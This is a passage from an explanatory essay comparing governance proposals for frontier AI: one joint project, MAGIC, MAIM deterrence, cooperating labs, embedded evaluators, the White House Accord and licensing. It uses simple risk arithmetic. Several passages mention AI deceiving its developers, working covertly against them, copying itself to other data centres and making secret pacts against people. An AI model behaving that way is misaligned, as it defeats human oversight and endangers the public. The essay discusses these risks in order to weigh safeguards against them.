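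Hadshar and Davidson oppose a merger mainly because it would concentrate power. No other Western organisation would have comparable systems or as much expertise to expose malpractice. The project would have little commercial reason to sell its best models, which would leave everyone else weaker. It would also be closely tied to the US government, and a few insiders could more easily train the AI to be secretly loyal to them. Rules could limit these risks, for example by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, but Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would hold against a project with that much power. Without competitors, it would have to sell good products only as long as the policy lasted.

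They expect a merger to do little about AI takeover. They think it would probably intensify the race with China, that governments could feasibly regulate racing among Western companies without a merger, and that competition on safety would offset some of the harm. They also put the risk of a misalignment catastrophe below 10%, lower than many others do, so the danger from powerful humans weighs more in their overall judgment.

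Their expectation about takeover is hard to reconcile with either simple rule for how many misaligned lineages it takes to cause a catastrophe. Suppose there are three Western lineages and one Chinese one, each with an independent 20% chance of being misaligned. If one misaligned lineage is enough for catastrophe, merging the Western three cuts the total risk from 59% to 36%. Fiercer racing would have to raise each remaining lineage's risk from 20% to 36% to cancel that benefit. If one aligned lineage is enough to prevent catastrophe, the same merger raises the total risk from 0.16% to 4%, even without extra racing. A merger would leave the risk about the same only if the truth lay between these rules or changes in racing happened to offset the benefit.

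The premise about regulation also looks weaker than it did in 2024, since the main American arrangement for restraining frontier developers was still voluntary in December 2026. Hadshar and Davidson warn that their best guess could easily be wrong, and they think how well a project is run matters more than how many projects there are.

### The case for one joint project

Advocates of a single project most want someone to have the power to halt development. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that private start-ups couldn't protect superintelligence from foreign spies and that the US government would have to take charge. A secure national lead would then give the project time to get alignment right. This applies the margin-for-safety argument to a whole country and has the same weakness, since that time runs out if the rival catches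 up.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, addresses this by including the rivals. The consortium's member states would jointly run one institution to develop advanced AI and ban such development everywhere else. The institution would focus on safety, keep its work highly secure and share the benefits among the members. Companies could still build narrow systems. For someone who accepts Scher's urn argument, this proposal is close to ideal.

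The proposal depends on an effective ban but does not cover how governments would agree on one or enforce it. Suppose an unhurried consortium has a 5% chance of building a misaligned system, and there is a 25% chance that some country secretly rushes to build its own, which would have a 40% chance of being misaligned. If one misaligned system is enough for catastrophe, the total risk is 14.5%, and the secret project accounts for about two thirds of it.

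Allison Duettmann of Foresight Institute raises other objections in *Multipolar AI is Underrated*. People inside a single powerful organisation would compete for control of it, and the ruthless would often win. Thieves and extortionists would have one obvious target. A lone organisation would probably spend less on trying to break its own AI than a whole industry does, so its AI could deceive it more easily. Joint ownership would help with the internal struggle for control, because member governments would watch one another. The consortium could reduce the risk of deception by training two or three separate AI lineages and using each to check the others. That would provide some technical diversity without commercial rivalry, although teams under the same management might well come to share methods and mistakes.

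### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that states would do nothing while a rival built a decisive weapon. They propose a form of deterrence called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, others sabotage its project. They have reason to because that state might lose control of its AI, or keep control and use it against them.

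Sabotage could mean secretly degrading a training run or physically destroying a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think that such projects are relatively easy to sabotage and that the major powers are therefore already close to this kind of deterrence. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. They also want tight control over chips and model weights to keep dangerous AI from terrorists.

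MAIM would leave several lineages in place and limit how far any one state could pull ahead. It is also unusual in that a foreign government could stop a dangerous training run when the developer's own government wouldn't.

But the threat has to be very reliable. Suppose a state values dominance at 100, coexistence at 40 and the aftermath of a sabotaged bid at 20. A bid is then worthwhile if it has more than a 25% chance of success. A rival that notices 80% of bids and stops 90% of those it notices will stop 72% of bids overall. That leaves a 28% chance of success, so the state isn't deterred. Two such rivals acting independently would cut the chance to about 8%, which is low enough to deter it.

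More states can make deterrence stronger, but they also raise the chance of a mistaken attack. If each state has a 5% chance of misreading an ordinary project as a bid for dominance, five states have a 23% chance of making at least one such mistake. These mistakes are plausible because AI progress is harder to see than a missile launch, which is a single visible event. AI companies improve their models every few weeks, and a breakthrough might come from a better algorithm running on chips that look no different from outside. Destroying a data centre could start a war between nuclear powers, and it could also destroy a careful developer's safety work.

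MAIM also does little about misalignment that arises in ordinary business. Several companies selling similar models don't look like one state's bid for dominance, so rival states might have no reason to act until a system was out of control. By then it might have copied itself to other data centres.

### Cooperating laboratories and better defenses

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, has proposed something between a single project and an open race. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he called for a network of nonprofit laboratories that would cooperate on safe AI and on defenses against rogue systems. They would be independent of companies, which may put profit first, and of governments, which may want military or political advantage. He wanted several laboratories so that if one lost control of its AI, or its leaders misused it, the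 others would have similar systems with which to respond.

A network of laboratories that share their advances comes closer than most proposals to offering checks without a race. Its members would gain little by being first, and Gan's model of competing labs suggests that they would then slow down. But sharing also makes the lineages more alike, so if one system failed, the others might have the same fault. The network would also need enough money and chips to stay near the frontier. Unless governments restrained the existing companies, it would add lineages to the race rather than replace it.

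Duettmann grants that a world with many AIs could suffer from dangerous technology in many hands, constant takeover attempts and failures to cooperate. She recommends building defenses against these dangers rather than accepting a monopoly to avoid them. One of her examples is seL4, the core of an operating system. Each part can reach only what it has explicit permission to use, and engineers have proved mathematically that the parts stay isolated. Systems built on seL4 withstood attacks in a challenge run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Software like this would help against the weakness that attackers exploited most in 2026, since an AI that broke into one part could not easily reach the rest.

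She would also require the US National Security Agency to tell American companies about the flaws it knows of in their software. She suggests personal AI agents that help people cooperate by finding and negotiating agreements for them, perhaps with code that other agents can read, so that each can verify what the other will do. The risk is that AIs would use the same ability to make secret pacts against people, as Yudkowsky expects.

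Duettmann's proposal doesn't require anyone to agree to stop, so it is the least vulnerable to a defector. It is also the least able to halt a dangerous run, so the defenses have to be ready before the systems they must withstand. Foresight Institute funds such work with about $3–5 million a year, a tiny fraction of what developers spend on capability.

### What may competitors agree on?

Developers could also stay separate but cooperate directly. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways to do this, including testing each other's models, reporting accidents and near misses, exchanging alignment methods, pooling chips for safety work, and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. Some sharing already happens through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

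American competition law makes the last item risky. The Sherman Act restricts agreements between competitors, partly because companies that agree to produce less can charge more. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a joint slowdown could count as an agreement to restrict output or innovation, and that existing protection for joint research covers such a slowdown only partly. In December 2024, regulators also withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and they had not replaced them by July 2026, according to the newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel*.

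In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to let companies discuss safety. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption, since the two together could shield them from challengers. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a small group of commercially aligned companies writing the rules.

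OpenAI saw no need for a waiver. It had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks without one, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, citing Bloomberg. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, likewise said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

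Amodei and OpenAI could both be right, because they have different agreements in mind. In 2014 American regulators said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Mondaq points out that their statement doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The law is therefore clearest about cooperation that does little to slow the race. Such cooperation could still make every developer's models safer, but it doesn't give a developer time to stop.

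Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a limited antitrust exemption. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported the effort to attach an exemption to the annual defense bill. Asianet Newsable describes the proposal as covering information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. On that description, companies could warn each other about a rogue system but would not be clearly permitted to agree on a slower pace. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had asked for a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

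### Inspectors inside the companies

An outside evaluator can inspect several rivals without competing with any of them. In a pilot that began in February 2026, METR examined the risks of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) records that each company gave the evaluators access to its most capable internal models.

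The companies still decide much of what an evaluator may see and publish. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published account. In September, Amodei proposed going much further with *embedded evaluators*, who would work inside a company with roughly an employee's access.

Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies already had a joint business group, and Anthropic would pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that other evaluators objected in an open letter, saying embedded evaluators shouldn't have significant other business with the companies they assess.

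The arrangement with METR that Anthropic announced on October 15 looks stronger. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, though they can't see customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that other evaluators get less. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs permission to publish.

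OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. Zvi Mowshowitz sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Apollo Research will have six people there for four months, looking for signs that models work covertly against their developers.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but can't publish results about internal-only models.
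- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

These are substantial investigations, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. But Mowshowitz argues they give evaluators much less than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. The projects are short, the evaluators can talk only to some employees, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the terms as a retreat.

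Suppose, for illustration, that three developers each have an independent 20% chance of building a misaligned system, and that an evaluator finds half of such systems in time for the developer to fix them. If one misaligned lineage is enough for catastrophe, the risk falls from 49% to 27% when all three developers take part, but only to 35% when one refuses to admit evaluators. If one aligned lineage is enough to prevent catastrophe, one refusal adds much less risk, since the risk falls from 0.8% to 0.1% with all three taking part and to 0.2% with two.

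The example assumes that the developer acts on what the evaluator finds. Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can report a dangerous run, but they have no authority to stop it. Using the same evaluator everywhere also creates a shared weakness. Because METR sees all the lineages, it may notice a fault that appears in several of them, but if its methods miss that fault in one company's models, they may miss it in the others too.

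### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) The one-page text commits each company to four layers of control, described in Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The company monitors its models during training and use, including for attempts to hack other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently, and a committee of independent board members makes sure the company fixes any problems.

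The Accord sets no single testing method and no common government-appointed auditor, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Leaving these choices to each company keeps the lineages independent, but it also lets a company choose a lenient auditor. No Chinese developer has signed the Accord.

When the companies met officials on December 3, they agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee review compliance by the January date, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Most of the Accord was therefore still a plan in early December. Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators working,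 so the auditor deadline may change more at the other companies.

The Accord is voluntary, and a company that ignored it would risk its reputation but break no law. A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its creation in October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Ferguson is one of its leaders (Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists the others). He distrusts antitrust exemptions, so the task force may be reluctant to recommend a joint slowdown.

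Congress could make similar commitments mandatory. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, would require frontier developers to plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent verification. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that one of its sponsors hoped for a hearing in November. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the midterms. On December 1, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, wrote that the shape of AI legislation was still unclear.

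### When do common rules become centralisation?

A licensing body could go further than these voluntary measures and forbid a training run. Hadshar and Davidson would still count a world with such a body as one with several projects, while Scher would call the arrangement centralisation. The table compares licensing with the other proposals.

| Proposal | Frontier lineages left | Who can stop a dangerous run | Who inspects | If one party defects |
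|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Western project | One in the West, plus China's | The project or the US government | Mostly the US government | China was never bound |
| MAGIC | One | The member states | The member states | Members must enforce the ban |
| MAIM | Several | Any state able to sabotage it | Rival states, partly by spying | Sabotage, possibly war |
| Bengio's network | Several | Each laboratory | The laboratories, by sharing work | The others respond with similar AI |
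| Duettmann's multipolar world | Many | No central body | Outside testers and users | Defenses limit the damage |
| Embedded evaluators | All current ones | Only the developer | Evaluators the developer chooses | Bad publicity |
| White House Accord | All current ones | The company and its board | An auditor the company chooses | Bad publicity |
| Licensing | Several | The licensing body | The licensing body | Legal penalties within its territory |

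A proposal can keep many companies in the market and still centralise AI development. Hadshar and Davidson also suggest a central project that would do only pretraining and safety testing, then share nearly frontier models with many private companies to adapt and sell. This would spread commercial power, but every company would be building on the same project's models. They also suggest requiring the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one. That would shorten the leader's lead, but rivals might end up relying on copies of its earlier models instead of developing their own.

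Licensing keeps lineages separate, but its rules can still make them alike. Suppose each of three lineages has a 20% chance of being misaligned. There is a 10% chance that they share one outcome, so that all are aligned or all are misaligned, and otherwise their outcomes are independent. Strict rules halve each lineage's chance of misalignment to 10%, but they also require every developer to use the same approved methods, which raises the chance of a shared outcome to 50%. If one misaligned lineage is enough to cause a catastrophe, the rules cut the risk from 46% to about 19%. If one aligned lineage is enough to prevent it, they raise the risk from 2.7% to about 5%. In that case, halving each lineage's chance of misalignment without making the lineages more alike would have cut the risk to about 1%.

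A regulator could therefore keep more of the benefit of several lineages by setting the standard of evidence developers must meet and letting them choose their own methods. It could also have different evaluators test different lineages. This would be less uniform than one approved procedure, and some developers would choose worse methods than others, so the approach would suit Scher less than someone who trusts aligned systems to contain misaligned ones.

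A licensing body that owns no models would also have much less power than a single project, which partly addresses Hadshar and Davidson's main worry. But officials could still abuse the power to refuse a licence, for instance by protecting a favoured company from competitors. Ferguson fears the leading developers would like that kind of protection. And an American licensing body couldn't stop a training run in China.
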